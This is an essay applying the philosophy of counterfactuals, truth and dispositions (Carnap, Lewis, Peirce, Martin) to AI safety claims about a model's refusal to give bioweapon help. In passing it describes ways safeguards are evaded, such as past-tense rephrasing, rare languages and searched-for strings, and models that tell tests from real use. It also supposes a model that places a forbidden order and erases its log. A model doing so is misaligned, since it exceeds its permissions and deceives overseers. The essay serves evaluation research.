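# What it means to establish that a model would not behave dangerously under untested conditions

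## The claim and the terms needed to state it

A safety claim about an AI model is a statement that the model would not behave dangerously in a stated range of conditions, including some that nobody has tried. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and governments and customers rely on them. Whether testing can support these claims is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, because philosophers have long argued over sentences of the form "if A were to happen, B would follow" where A never happens.

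Suppose a company about to release a model publishes this sentence, the weapons claim: "If a person with no training in biology asked the model for help in making a biological weapon, the model would not give instructions that work." The example is invented, but real companies have had to consider whether their models could give such help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than a hundred experts, records that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

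### What happens when someone asks

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer has adjusted by training on text. Given an input, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers, which Bengio and colleagues list among the shortcomings of current systems.

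Most users never interact with a model on its own. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. A filter might stop the request for a weapon before it reaches the model. The weapons claim could then be true of the system but false of the model inside it, and it would not hold if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filter.

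Evaluation means running the model or system in chosen conditions and recording what it does. Deployment means making it available for real use. A condition is the whole situation a model is in: its input, its tools and permissions, and its surroundings. The test record lists the conditions evaluators have tried and the behaviour they observed in each, and it is clean if it contains nothing dangerous. Any condition not in the record is untested. The weapons claim might hold because the model lacks the knowledge, which is a matter of capability (what it would usually succeed in doing if it tried), or because it tends to refuse, which is a matter of propensity.

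### The word "if"

The "if" in the weapons claim cannot be the "if" of elementary logic, which is called the material conditional. A material conditional, written A ⊃ B, is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Suppose that no untrained person ever asks this model for a weapon. The material version of the claim is then true, but so is the material version of its opposite, that the model would provide complete instructions. On this reading, any safety claim about a situation that never arises would be true, regardless of how the model would behave in that situation.

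The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met this problem in trying to define "soluble in water". Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, considered the obvious definition, that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever it is in water:

Soluble(x) ≡ for every time t, (InWater(x, t) ⊃ Dissolves(x, t))

He then considered a match that he had burnt up completely the day before. Nobody ever put that match in water and nobody can now, so "InWater" is false of it at every time. Every instance of the conditional is therefore true, and the wooden match is soluble under the definition.

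Carnap concluded that no definition of this kind could work. He proposed instead that if x is put into water at t, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves at t. This rule gives "soluble" a meaning only for objects that are tested, so it leaves the burnt match undecided. To decide it, he added a law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been put into water and did not dissolve, so the match was not soluble. The law still gives no answer for a substance that nobody has ever tested.

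A claim about an untested condition needs a law that connects that condition to ones that have been tested. Chemistry has very good laws of this kind, but good ones are scarce for language models. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

The material conditional also fails in everyday reasoning. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) imagined a true-or-false survey with the item "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." Being sure that China will stay out is not a reason to answer "true". Stalnaker developed a better procedure from a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, in which one adds the "if" clause to one's beliefs hypothetically, changes only what consistency requires, and checks whether the rest of the sentence then holds.

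Stalnaker turned this procedure for deciding what to believe into a condition for truth by using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On his account, "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the world where A holds and that otherwise differs least from the actual one. David Lewis amended this in 1973 because several worlds may tie for closest, and he required B to be true in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out Lewis's account. Sentences with this sort of "if" are called would-conditionals or counterfactuals.

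This analysis applies to the weapons claim a week after release, when nobody has yet made the request. In the closest worlds where an untrained person makes it, the weights, the filter and the laws of physics are the same as in ours, and the only differences are those needed for someone to type the question. If the model gives no working instructions in any of these worlds, the claim is true. Its truth doesn't depend on what the model would do if the company had trained it differently.

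Suppose, though, that the question could as easily have come in English as in Spanish, and that the model would refuse in English and comply in Spanish. Stalnaker's rule selects a single world, so either "it would not help" or "it would help" has to be true, and something has to determine which language the question is in. Lewis's rule makes both sentences false and "it *might* help" true, because Lewis treated "might help" as the exact denial of "would not help". Lewis's rule seems to fit a safety claim better, since a reader would hardly accept that the weapons claim was true because the imagined questioner happened to write in English.

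On both accounts, adding a condition to the "if" clause of a true conditional can make it false, which cannot happen with the material conditional. Stalnaker's example is a match that would light if struck, but not if soaked overnight and then struck. For language models, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, got round a model's safety training. So "if a novice asked, the model would not help" can be true while "if a novice asked in the past tense, the model would not help" is false, without contradiction. Evaluators who establish the plain conditional have not established any of the more detailed ones.

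Which worlds count as close also depends on who is speaking and why. Lewis accepted this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy all contemporary accounts give context some such role. A company thinking of ordinary customers may regard the past-tense request as remote, while someone trying to defeat the safeguards would find it an obvious next thing to type. The two can disagree about the weapons claim even if they agree on every fact about the model. The company can resolve this by stating the range of conditions it means.

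### Four readings of "would not"

Even with the "if" settled, the weapons claim can mean four different things.

On the strict reading, the claim is that the model never gives working instructions under any condition in the stated range, so a single transcript in which it does would refute the claim. Few models that sample their outputs could satisfy this reading, because such models assign a nonzero probability to almost every string of tokens.

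The rate reading replaces "never" with a number: the model gives working instructions in fewer than, say, one in a million such requests. One bad answer does not refute this claim, but bad answers too frequent to be luck do. The number means little until someone specifies which requests it covers, because the test distribution (how often each kind of condition occurs in testing) may differ greatly from the deployment distribution (how often each occurs in real use). An average can also hide a condition in which the model always fails. Suppose one request in ten million contains an odd phrase that always makes the model comply, and the model refuses all other requests. The rate is below one in a million, but anyone who learns the phrase can get the instructions every time. A company worried about deliberate misuse would therefore have to keep the rate below p in each condition separately.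 Leitgeb (2012) builds a related idea into the conditional itself, developing a probabilistic variant of Lewis's truth condition partly to make it slightly easier for some counterfactuals to be true.

Stalnaker and Lewis supply the nearest-conditions reading. On this reading, the claim is true if the model gives no working instructions in the conditions most like the actual ones, so a failure under some bizarre input does not refute it. This works better for claims about whether a match would light if struck than for claims about weapons, because people who want a weapon will look for the bizarre input, and once they have found it, the remote condition is the actual one. The reading is also hard to apply when chance is involved. If refusal is very probable but not certain, it is unclear whether worlds in which the random draw goes the other way are any less similar to the actual world than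 the rest. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, discusses this kind of problem and concludes that the case against Lewis's original account is strong.

Finally, the claim can be about the model itself. On the disposition reading, the model has no disposition to give such help, where a disposition is a property, like fragility or solubility, that appears only in suitable conditions. The claim would be true because of how the model's weights are arranged, just as the match was insoluble because of the nature of wood. A model could have the disposition and still pass every test, if no test happened to bring it out. A single display of the behaviour in suitable conditions could refute the claim. So could a white-box test, which involves examining the model's internals, if it found the mechanism behind the behaviour. These tests are currently weak, because researchers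 often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

Whether a counterexample refutes the claim depends on how the claim is read. Say a researcher runs an automated search and, after 50,000 attempts, finds one meaningless string of characters that gets working instructions out of the model. The strict claim is then false. The claim about a rate of one in a million may well still be true, because attempts in a deliberate search are not a sample of what users type. The nearest-conditions claim is also still true if no ordinary user would ever produce the string. Whether the model has the disposition depends on whether the string counts as a suitable condition for showing it, and people can reasonably differ about that. A company and its critics could argue over whether the claim had failed without noticing that they meant different things by it.

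### Conditions that nobody has tried

Untested conditions also come in three kinds. The first kind includes conditions that resemble the tested ones but that evaluators didn't happen to test. If evaluators test 5,000 phrasings of the weapons request drawn at random from a larger pool, the remaining phrasings are of this kind, and ordinary sampling statistics applies to them.

Other untested conditions differ in kind from anything in the test record. The evaluators may have asked their questions in single chat messages, while a customer lets the model work for days with a web browser and an account at a laboratory supplier. Testing more chat messages would not sample that kind of use. It can be hard to tell whether a condition differs in kind from those tested. Bengio and colleagues give prompts in languages uncommon in the training data as a case where safeguards can fail, though evaluators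 might see a request in a rare language as just another phrasing.

The remaining conditions are ones that somebody could set up but should not, such as having novices follow the model's instructions with a live pathogen.

### Refuting, verifying and the evaluation gap

On the strict reading, the weapons claim is a general statement, so one failure refutes it, but no finite list of refusals verifies it. Carnap made this point about laws of physics, which have infinitely many instances. A model's possible inputs are finite in number because their length is limited, but there are still far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different inputs of 100 tokens, even if the tools and surroundings stay the same. A growing record of refusals without a failure can still confirm the claim, in the sense of raising its probability.

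Carnap warned that the slogan "not verifiable but falsifiable" is not quite correct. Even the sentence "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" has endless consequences that one could go on checking, so no finite set of observations verifies it completely. This matters for the weapons claim because a transcript full of instructions refutes it only if the instructions work, and saying that they work asserts another would-conditional, about what would happen if someone followed them. Biologists can judge that the steps look right, but nobody ought to run the decisive experiment of following them.

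A safety claim can be neither proved nor refuted with certainty, so somebody has to decide how much confirmation is enough. Carnap held that observations constrain this decision, but that neither they nor any general rule fully determines it. Establishing a safety claim therefore means supporting it well enough that a stated standard justifies acting on it. Engineers use "verify" in a similarly modest sense. Song and colleagues use it to mean providing justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, and the justifications may be qualitative.

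Current evaluations fall short of any demanding standard. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. In one study they cite, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Song and colleagues note that evaluations of a system's values can also give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment.

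These studies concern bad advice and expressed values, so they bear on the weapons claim only by analogy. They do show that a model can score well and still behave badly. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Mature safety-critical industries often require their systems to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds. Computer scientists could not yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system would avoid a specific harmful behaviour, based on evidence published up to December 2025. A company that chose the rate reading of the weapons claim would therefore have trouble defending any particular value of p.

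## Peirce's diamond: whether there is a fact about behaviour that is never tested

However long a company tests a model, some conditions will never be tried. One might say that there is no fact about how the model would behave in them. The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce said nearly that about an untested diamond in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), but he retracted it in 1905. If his first view was right, people who argue over a safety claim about a condition that never arises are arguing only about words.

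### A diamond burnt in cotton

Peirce's rule for making the meaning of a concept clear is to list the effects we think the thing has that might conceivably matter in practice. He held that our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. Philosophers call this rule the pragmatic maxim, and pragmatism began with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* gives the example of vinegar. If vinegar is acetic acid, then litmus paper dipped in it will turn red, and someone with a list of such conditionals has the clearest idea of vinegar that Peirce thought possible.

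Peirce's simplest case was hardness. To call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He then supposed that a diamond formed inside a cushion of soft cotton and stayed there until it burnt up. He thought it would not be false to say that this diamond was soft. People could even say that all hard bodies are perfectly soft until something touches them, and that they harden as the pressure rises. That would be a clumsy way to talk, but it would not misreport any fact. He concluded that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is a question about the clearest way to arrange the facts, not a question of fact.

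Peirce reached the same conclusion about a man who is ashamed of something he did and wonders whether he could have resisted. It is true that the man would have done otherwise if he had willed to, when he is asking whether to blame himself, and equally true that he would have given in however he struggled, when he is thinking about the force of the temptation. Peirce did not object to a false supposition having contradictory results, and the material conditional also allows this.

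Suppose that a company trains a model, tests it for a month in a chat window, then withdraws it and deletes every copy of the weights for reasons unrelated to safety. Nobody ever tested the model in condition C, where it has a web browser and an account with a laboratory supplier, and an untrained user asks it to order materials for a biological weapon. An engineer later says that the model would have refused in C, and a critic says that it would have placed the order. On Peirce's view of 1878, neither is mistaken, because they agree on all the facts and differ only in how they arrange them. A company could then prevent any safety claim about an untested condition from being wrong by making sure that nobody ever tested it.

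This view fits badly with the rest of Peirce's paper. A few pages before the diamond example, he says that a belief is a habit of acting, and that what the habit is depends on how it might lead someone to act in any circumstances that could occur, "no matter how improbable they may be". Two people can therefore behave alike all their lives and still have different habits. It is hard to see why a person's habits should depend on what would happen in circumstances that never arise if a diamond's hardness does not.

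Peirce also hedged. He admitted that it makes very little difference whether we call a stone in the darkness of the ocean floor brilliant, but added that someone may fish it up tomorrow. Similarly, if a company archives a model's weights, someone can still run the model in C. Once the weights are deleted, no one can, just as no one can test a diamond that has burnt up.

### "Would be" and "will be"

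Peirce (1905), in *What Pragmatism Is*, renamed his doctrine "pragmaticism" because he disliked how other writers were using "pragmatism". Its sequel, *Issues of Pragmaticism*, in the same volume of *The Monist*, returned to the diamond. Peirce wrote that his 1878 article had glossed over the point for a general readership, or perhaps because he had wavered himself. He still allowed that whether to call the diamond hard was a question of nomenclature, but he called it an "abominable falsehood" to say that it was *merely* that. He argued that to name a thing is to classify it, and that a classification is true or false depending on whether the general kind behind it is real or invented.

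Peirce then imagined that someone had sent for a piece of corundum to scratch the diamond with, but that the diamond burned before the corundum arrived. Even untested, the stone had been a crystal of pure carbon. Someone could have measured its density and how it bent light without pressing on it, and scientists believed that hardness went with some of these properties. Every other diamond was hard. Peirce found it absurd that a late delivery of corundum should decide whether this diamond's hardness was real.

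Three decades after Peirce, Carnap treated the burnt match in much the same way, but Peirce's conclusion was stronger. Carnap needed a law so that the word "soluble" would apply to the match at all, whereas Peirce held that the diamond's hardness consists in the truth of a general conditional, that if anyone were to press on it, it would resist.

Peirce argued that such conditionals can be true, in a passage that Schmidt (2020) reprints in *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism* among 61 formulations of the maxim. He held that the meaning of any idea lies in conditional resolutions of the form "in such circumstances I would act so". If that is what meaning is, these conditionals must be capable of being true, which for Peirce meant expressing something that is the case whatever anybody thinks. He concluded that some possibilities must be real.

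Legg and Misak, in *Charles Sanders Peirce on Necessity*, quote a manuscript in which Peirce identified his original mistake. He had thought that "what would be could be resolved into what will be". On that assumption, "the diamond would resist" summarises what happens whenever something presses on the diamond, and if nothing ever does, there is nothing to summarise. Peirce also changed the wording of the maxim. Schmidt quotes a 1901 draft in which the meaning of a concept lies in what it "will surely bring to pass", and a 1907 draft that refers to the effects the object "would have".

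Phyllis Chiasson, a writer on Peirce, suggested on a mailing list in 2014 that he might only have put an old view more clearly, rather than changed his mind. Gary Richmond replied with two passages from 1905. In one, Peirce says outright that he had gone too far towards nominalism, the doctrine that only particular things are real and general kinds are just names. Chiasson wrote back that this information had overturned one of her assumptions.

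The more persuasive part of the retraction, at least for people who make decisions about models, concerns conduct. Peirce wrote that the question was whether it would have been wise to do something whose success depended on the diamond resisting a scratch, not what did happen to the diamond. Suppose that, before the deletion, a customer had asked to connect the model to its supplier account and the company had refused. Whether the refusal was prudent or needlessly lost a sale depends on what the model would have done in C. People decline to run certain tests, and to allow certain uses, because of what they think would happen, so the trial they declined cannot be what makes the claim they rely on true.

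Peirce's older notion of possibility still appears in safety reports. From 1867, as Legg and Misak explain, he called a thing possible if it was consistent with what a person knew. From about 1896 he moved towards possibilities that hold whether or not anyone knows of them. Bengio and colleagues describe a possibility of the older kind when they record that developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Better tests could remove that possibility without any change to the model. By contrast, the claim that a particular model *could* help a novice is about the model, and its truth does not depend on what the developer knows.

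### Unrefuted so far

A claim is unrefuted so far if nothing in the test record overturns it. It *will* never be refuted if nobody ever obtains evidence that overturns it for good. It *would* never be refuted if no evidence would overturn it for good, however far people pursued the inquiry. I include "for good" because misleading evidence can seem to refute a true claim for a while. For example, a logging fault may make it look as though a model placed an order, until someone finds the fault.

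If a claim would never be refuted, whatever tests people ran, then it will never be refuted, because what people do find is part of what they could have found. The reverse is not true for the deleted model. Nobody will ever refute the engineer or the critic, because the one experiment that could decide between them is no longer possible. If someone had run the model in C before it was deleted, the result would have refuted at least one of them. If random token sampling had made the model refuse in six runs out of ten, the result would have refuted both, and the surviving claim would have been about how often the model refuses.

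Peirce needed this distinction for his account of truth. In 1878, he called truth the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and by "fated" he meant only sure to come true. His example was the measurement of the speed of light. One investigator studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use apparatus on earth. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves his method. He wrote that even if everyone accepted some arbitrary opinion for as long as the human race lasted, the true opinion would still be the one that a later species would reach if it investigated.

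The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) quotes later versions of Peirce's account that replace fate with a conditional. By 1908 he described truth as the satisfaction that "would ultimately be found" if people pushed inquiry to its end. On this account, the engineer is right if enough inquiry would have led people to settle permanently on her answer. That inquiry can draw on the month of chats, the training data, other models the company trained in the same way, and whatever somebody could have learnt from the weights while they existed.

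Peirce's view, as Legg and Misak put it, is that truth is what is indefeasible, meaning what would best stand up to all experience and reasoning if we investigated as far as we fruitfully could. (Safety engineers now use "indefeasible" more narrowly, for confidence that no remaining doubt would change a decision.) Nobody can tell that one of their own beliefs is indefeasible in Peirce's sense. Legg and Misak join this view to his fallibilism, the doctrine that any belief might turn out to be wrong. A thinker should be ready to "dump his whole cart-load of beliefs" the moment experience goes against them. An engineer can believe on these terms that the model would have refused, and act on that belief, but her claim is only ever unrefuted so far.

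### James, Dewey and Misak

William James, the psychologist who made pragmatism famous, was more interested in how beliefs work from day to day. In *Pragmatism* (1907) he compared truth to a credit system. Most of our beliefs pass as long as nothing challenges them, just as banknotes pass as long as nobody refuses them. But the system needs cash somewhere, which for James meant beliefs that somebody has checked directly. He reserved "absolutely true" for what no further experience will ever alter, an ideal point towards which he thought our temporary truths converge.

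During the model's month in the chat window, people accepted the claim that it would refuse in C because it had refused in chat, though they had no evidence from C itself. After the deletion, nobody can test the claim. If "absolutely true" means what no experience *will* ever alter, then the engineer's claim and the critic's both qualify, although they contradict each other. James's definition needs the change that Peirce made in 1905, from "will" to "would". James came close to it in the same lecture, when he allowed that later experience can show what *was* true even though no one at the time had been led to it.

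John Dewey held that a claim is strictly neither true nor false until inquiry has settled it. He called an unsettled claim a proposition, meaning a working hypothesis that may be more or less relevant, and a settled one a judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey came to think that the word "truth" had too many unwanted associations, and by 1938 he preferred the term "warranted assertibility".

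On Dewey's terms, neither the engineer nor the critic has said anything true or false, because no one looked into C. If a researcher later put ten sister models through C and all ten refused, the engineer's sentence might become a warranted judgment about the deleted model. Dewey's account fairly describes what a company is entitled to publish, but it is less convincing about mistakes. If the company had skipped the test, connected the model to the supplier account and watched it place the order, most people would say that the safety claim had been false when the company made it. Dewey can say that the claim was unwarranted, but that criticises the company's methods and would apply equally if the model had behaved well.

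Cheryl Misak, a contemporary philosopher, has revised Peirce's account so that it no longer relies on fate or on a final day when inquiry ends. Once nobody can improve a belief any further, she writes, "there is no point in withholding the title 'true' from it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She presents this as an account of what people commit themselves to when they call a belief true, not as a definition of truth. If the engineer asserts that the model would have refused, she commits herself to expecting that further evidence would support her claim, including evidence from people trying to make the model fail. She also commits herself to giving up the claim if the evidence did not support it.

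Misak's version also does not guarantee that every question has an answer. Legg and Misak report that Peirce treated bivalence, the principle that each statement is either true or false, as something inquirers have to assume to do their work. They also report that by 1902 he had rejected his earlier view that every intelligible question must have an answer that someone could find. A researcher who studies sister models to learn about the deleted one has to assume that there is something to learn, and if every trace has gone, her assumption may have been wrong. Misak's account is the most usable of the four for someone writing a safety claim, because it turns the claim into a list of future findings that would require the writer to withdraw it.

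### A statement with endless tests

Safety claims are not unusual in going beyond anything that people have observed. C. I. Lewis (no relation of the David Lewis who worked on possible worlds) was, according to Legg and Misak, an explicit follower of Peirce on the revisability of belief. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) he argued that every ordinary statement about an object has this feature. He called such statements non-terminating judgments, because the work of checking them never terminates. Each one implies an unlimited number of smaller predictions, which have roughly this form:

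If appearance S is present and I do A, then in all probability experience E will follow.

The statement "there is a doorknob in front of me" implies that if I seem to see a doorknob and reach out in a certain way, then in all probability I will feel something round and solid. It implies a similar conditional for every other way of approaching a doorknob. Lewis insisted that the "if" is not the material conditional, because the prediction has to hold for the times when I do not reach out.

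The statement that a model refuses requests for weapons can be broken down into predictions in the same way. If I type the request in English, I will probably read a refusal, and likewise if I type it in French, after an hour of small talk, or with the browser switched on. In a 1901 draft that Schmidt reprints, Peirce wrote that when prediction after prediction comes true, we start to treat those predictions as a sample of all the consequences that anyone could ever draw from the hypothesis. An evaluator who tests mostly in English chat has reason to doubt that the sample is fair.

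In 1948 Roderick Chisholm argued against the idea that a factual statement implies any of these conditionals. Suppose that "this thing is red" (P) implies "if I look at it, it will appear red" (T). Then P together with any further statement Q must also imply T. But Q could be "I am looking in a light that makes red things appear some other colour." P and Q can both be true, and T is then false, so P does not imply T. A Q that has this effect exists for every statement of Lewis's kind.

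Chisholm's example of the red thing can easily be adapted to a model. Let P be "this model is disposed to refuse", let T be "if I type the request, I will read a refusal", and let Q be "a fault in the website is sending my messages to a different model". P and Q can both be true while T is false, because the other model may answer my request with instructions for a weapon. The same fault can send messages meant for a dangerous model to a harmless one, and then a perfect row of refusals is no evidence about the dangerous model. Transcripts are evidence about a model only if we assume a good deal about the set-up.

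Lewis replied in the same year that Chisholm had overlooked the words "in all probability". An outcome can be probable given some information and improbable once more is added. Suppose that when I type the request, P makes a refusal 99% probable, but P and Q together make it 1% probable. Both figures can be right if Q is rare. Even if a refusal is certain whenever Q is absent, Q can hold in at most 1 in 99 of the trials in which P holds and I type the request.

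The reply works for doorknobs and coloured lights, which nobody arranges in order to deceive. It is less reassuring about weapons requests, where Q might be an odd phrase that always makes a model comply, because people who want a weapon will look for that phrase and use it more often than it would occur by chance. The engineer has to say which Qs her claim allows for, just as the company in the weapons example had to say which conditions it meant.

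### Useful beliefs and lost facts

Bertrand Russell thought that James had confused truth with the benefits of believing. He took James to mean that a belief is true if holding it has good effects, and objected that it is easier to find out whether a belief is true in the ordinary sense than whether its effects are good on the whole. Russell later made fun of Dewey on similar grounds. He said that an ordinary person who is asked whether he had coffee with his breakfast tries to remember, but a disciple of Dewey has to believe first that he had it, then that he had not, and compare the consequences.

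The criticism has force against James's looser sentences. A company may find it useful indefinitely, for its reputation, to believe that its deleted model would have refused, but that does not make the belief true. James did add that he meant what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he tended to blur why true ideas are worth having with what truth is. Peirce and Misak have a better answer because they ask whether a belief would stand up to experience and argument, and the company's interest in the belief is not evidence for it.

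Peirce himself raised the problem of lost facts, such as details of history that nobody wrote down and the contents of ancient books of which no copy survives. If truth is what inquiry would arrive at, there may seem to be no truth about them. Peirce answered in 1878 that no one can say what inquiry will never reach. He pointed out that a few years earlier no one would have thought that people could find out what the stars are made of, and he argued that if science went on for a million or a billion years, no one could name a question that it would leave unsolved.

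This is encouraging, but recovering some facts against expectation does not show that every fact leaves a trace. For the deleted model, the optimism is more plausible than it sounds, because training is a computation. If the company kept the data, code and random seeds, and if its hardware gave the same results each time, someone could repeat the training and get the same weights. But large training runs often do not repeat exactly, and the company may have kept nothing.

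Peirce's revised view of 1905 supports a better reply. If what would happen doesn't depend on what will happen, inquiry can include what people would have found if they had looked while the evidence existed. Someone could have counted the books before the library burnt, and someone could have run the model in C on the day before the deletion. So there is a truth about the lost fact even though nobody will ever discover it. This reply requires Peirce to give up the hope that future investigators could answer every question, which he had more or less done by 1902.

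### Explaining truth by a "would"

That reply leans heavily on "would", and it invites the complaint that the account runs in a circle. Put schematically, the proposal is:

p is true = if people inquired far enough into p, they would settle on p.

The right-hand side is itself a conditional, q, and it explains nothing unless it is true. By the same rule, q is true if people who inquired far enough into q would settle on q. That gives a third conditional, and so on without end. The engineer's claim raises the difficulty at the first step, because p is already a statement about what would have happened, and someone puzzled about what could make such a statement true is given another of the same kind.

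A second difficulty is that inquiry can change the facts. The sentence "nobody will ever ask about this model again" may be true. If people investigated whether it was true, they would be asking about the model, which would make the sentence false, so they would not settle on it. The formula therefore counts a true sentence as untrue. The philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978.

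Both objections succeed against a definition of truth, so the best reply is not to offer one. Misak's account describes what someone commits to by asserting a claim, and it may use the word "would" without first explaining it. After 1905, Peirce accepted conditionals as real and did not try to reduce them to anything simpler. However, a pragmatist who takes this approach can tell the engineer what evidence she is answerable to, but not what about the model made her right or wrong. To explain that, she needs the weights and an account of how they worked, just as a chemist needs the structure of carbon to explain why diamonds are hard.

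### When nobody is left to find out

Russell also objected to Peirce, in 1939, that if "ultimately" means last in time, then truth depends on the opinions of the last man left alive on a cooling earth. The objection is stronger when the claim concerns a danger to the investigators. Suppose that in some condition a model would cause everyone's death. The claim that it would not is then false. But if the condition never arises, nobody refutes the claim, and if it does arise, nobody survives to record the refutation.

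A clean record is poor evidence in such a case. Suppose each trial of the condition has a probability r of killing everyone. Before the trials begin, the probability of n trials without disaster is (1 − r)^n, which is small if r or n is large. But anyone alive afterwards to read the record will find it clean, whatever r was. It is disputed whether survivors may still count their survival as evidence that r is small.

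Peirce gave part of an answer in 1878, when he wrote that if our race died out and another arose with the ability and the inclination to investigate, it would come to the true opinion. This is no use as a prediction, since there may be no such race. But if "would" is read as Peirce used it in 1905, the answer doesn't need actual successors, because the claim is false if investigators who were out of harm's way would find it false. They could find this out without running the fatal trial, by examining the weights or by trying the model in a copy of the condition where its actions had no effect on the outside world.

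The same problem comes up on a smaller scale. Suppose that, in condition C, a model would place the order and then erase the log. Evaluators who read only that log would see no sign of the order each time they tested C. The safety claim would still be false on Peirce's account, because anyone who asked the supplier for its record of the order would see what the model had done.

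## Martin's wire: properties that a test can disturb

Peirce came to hold that a diamond's hardness consists in the truth of a conditional: if anyone pressed on it, it would resist. Many later philosophers treated every disposition in this way. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), called the view the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to give R in response to C if and only if x would give R if C happened to x.

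Here C is a stimulus, such as a blow, R is a response, such as breaking, and both halves concern the same moment. If the analysis were correct, evaluators could find out whether a model is disposed to do R in C by putting it in C and observing its response, though other conditions would remain untested. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample in which carrying out the test changes the property that the tester wants to know about.

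### The wire and the machine

Martin's wire is dead, but it is attached to a machine that he called an electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If nothing touches the wire at noon, the machine stays idle and the wire stays dead, so the wire has no disposition at noon to conduct current when touched. Yet the conditional "if a conductor had touched the wire at noon, current would have flowed" is true, because the machine would have made the wire live.

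Martin also described the reverse case, in which the wire is live and the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. At noon the untouched wire has the disposition, but if a conductor had touched it, no current would have flowed. An electrician who checked both wires with a probe would get the wrong answer about each, however many times she repeated the check.

Lewis called a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone put it to the test. Some philosophers object to the example because of its timing. If the machine needs a moment to react, some current flows first, and the live wire shows its disposition after all. If the machine needs no time, the example relies on instantaneous causation, which is not how the world normally works. Lewis replied that many responses take time to complete. Electrocuting someone, for instance, requires enough current for long enough,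 and a fast circuit-breaker can stop that process partway, so the reversed machine could be an ordinary device.

Alan Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, offers a different reply: he agrees that the second wire is live, but denies that it is disposed to conduct when touched, because the machine prevents it from doing so. In his view, Martin's example refutes the conditional analysis of the everyday word "live", but not of the technical phrase "disposed to give R in response to C". Similarly, "this model is dangerous" can be true when "this model would give instructions if an evaluator asked" is false.

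### Masks and mimics

A glass packed in foam has the same brittle structure as any other glass, but it would not break if someone knocked the box. Philosophers call the foam a mask, meaning something that prevents the response to a stimulus without changing the underlying structure, whereas a fink would change that structure. A content filter masks a model's disposition to write instructions for a weapon if the model writes them and the filter deletes them before the user sees anything.

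A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In an example Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. While he is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if anyone struck it, but not in the way fragile things normally break. Lewis had no idea whether calling the dish fragile would be false or only misleading.

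He was sure about a similar case. HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the defences against other infections, but everyone still calls it a lethal virus. So "lethal", unlike "fragile", does not require a direct and standard process. "Dangerous", as people use it of models, seems closer to "lethal". If a model persuaded an unguarded second model to write the instructions, a company could hardly defend its safety claim by saying that the first model had not written them. A true mimic would be a harmless model that seemed dangerous because faulty test software pasted instructions from another file into its replies.

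### Repairing the analysis

Lewis's repair starts from the causal basis of a disposition, which is the property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass this is presumably the molecular structure. Without some refinements, his analysis is:

x is disposed to give R in response to C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if x were to undergo C and keep B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to give R.

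An intrinsic property is one that does not depend on a thing's surroundings. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it with a spell the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it would if it also kept its structure, so the new analysis rightly counts it as fragile. Lewis also required B to be everything the object itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise a glass with only half the necessary structure would count as fragile if the blow would supply the other half.

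Lewis showed that we cannot require the object's entire intrinsic character to stay fixed, though that would be simpler. A glass that stayed exactly the same when struck could not bend or vibrate, so it would not break.

Masks remain a problem. In 1998 Alexander Bird gave the example of someone who swallows a poison but survives by taking the antidote in time. The poison keeps its chemical structure throughout, so B is never removed and holding it fixed makes no difference.

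One answer is to write the exception into the stimulus, so that a poison is a substance disposed to kill when someone swallows it without its antidote. Lewis preferred this wording but suspected that the choice between it and talk of masks was only a matter of book-keeping. The wording works well when there is one known antidote. But if nobody can list everything that might interfere, and the exception becomes "unless something prevents it", no survivor could ever count against the claim. Martin had warned against the similar move of adding "other things being equal" to the simple analysis. Spelling out which things had to stay equal would mean naming the object's dispositions, which would make the analysis circular. A safety claim is similarly empty if a company promises refusals "under normal conditions" and then counts as abnormal every condition in which the model failed.

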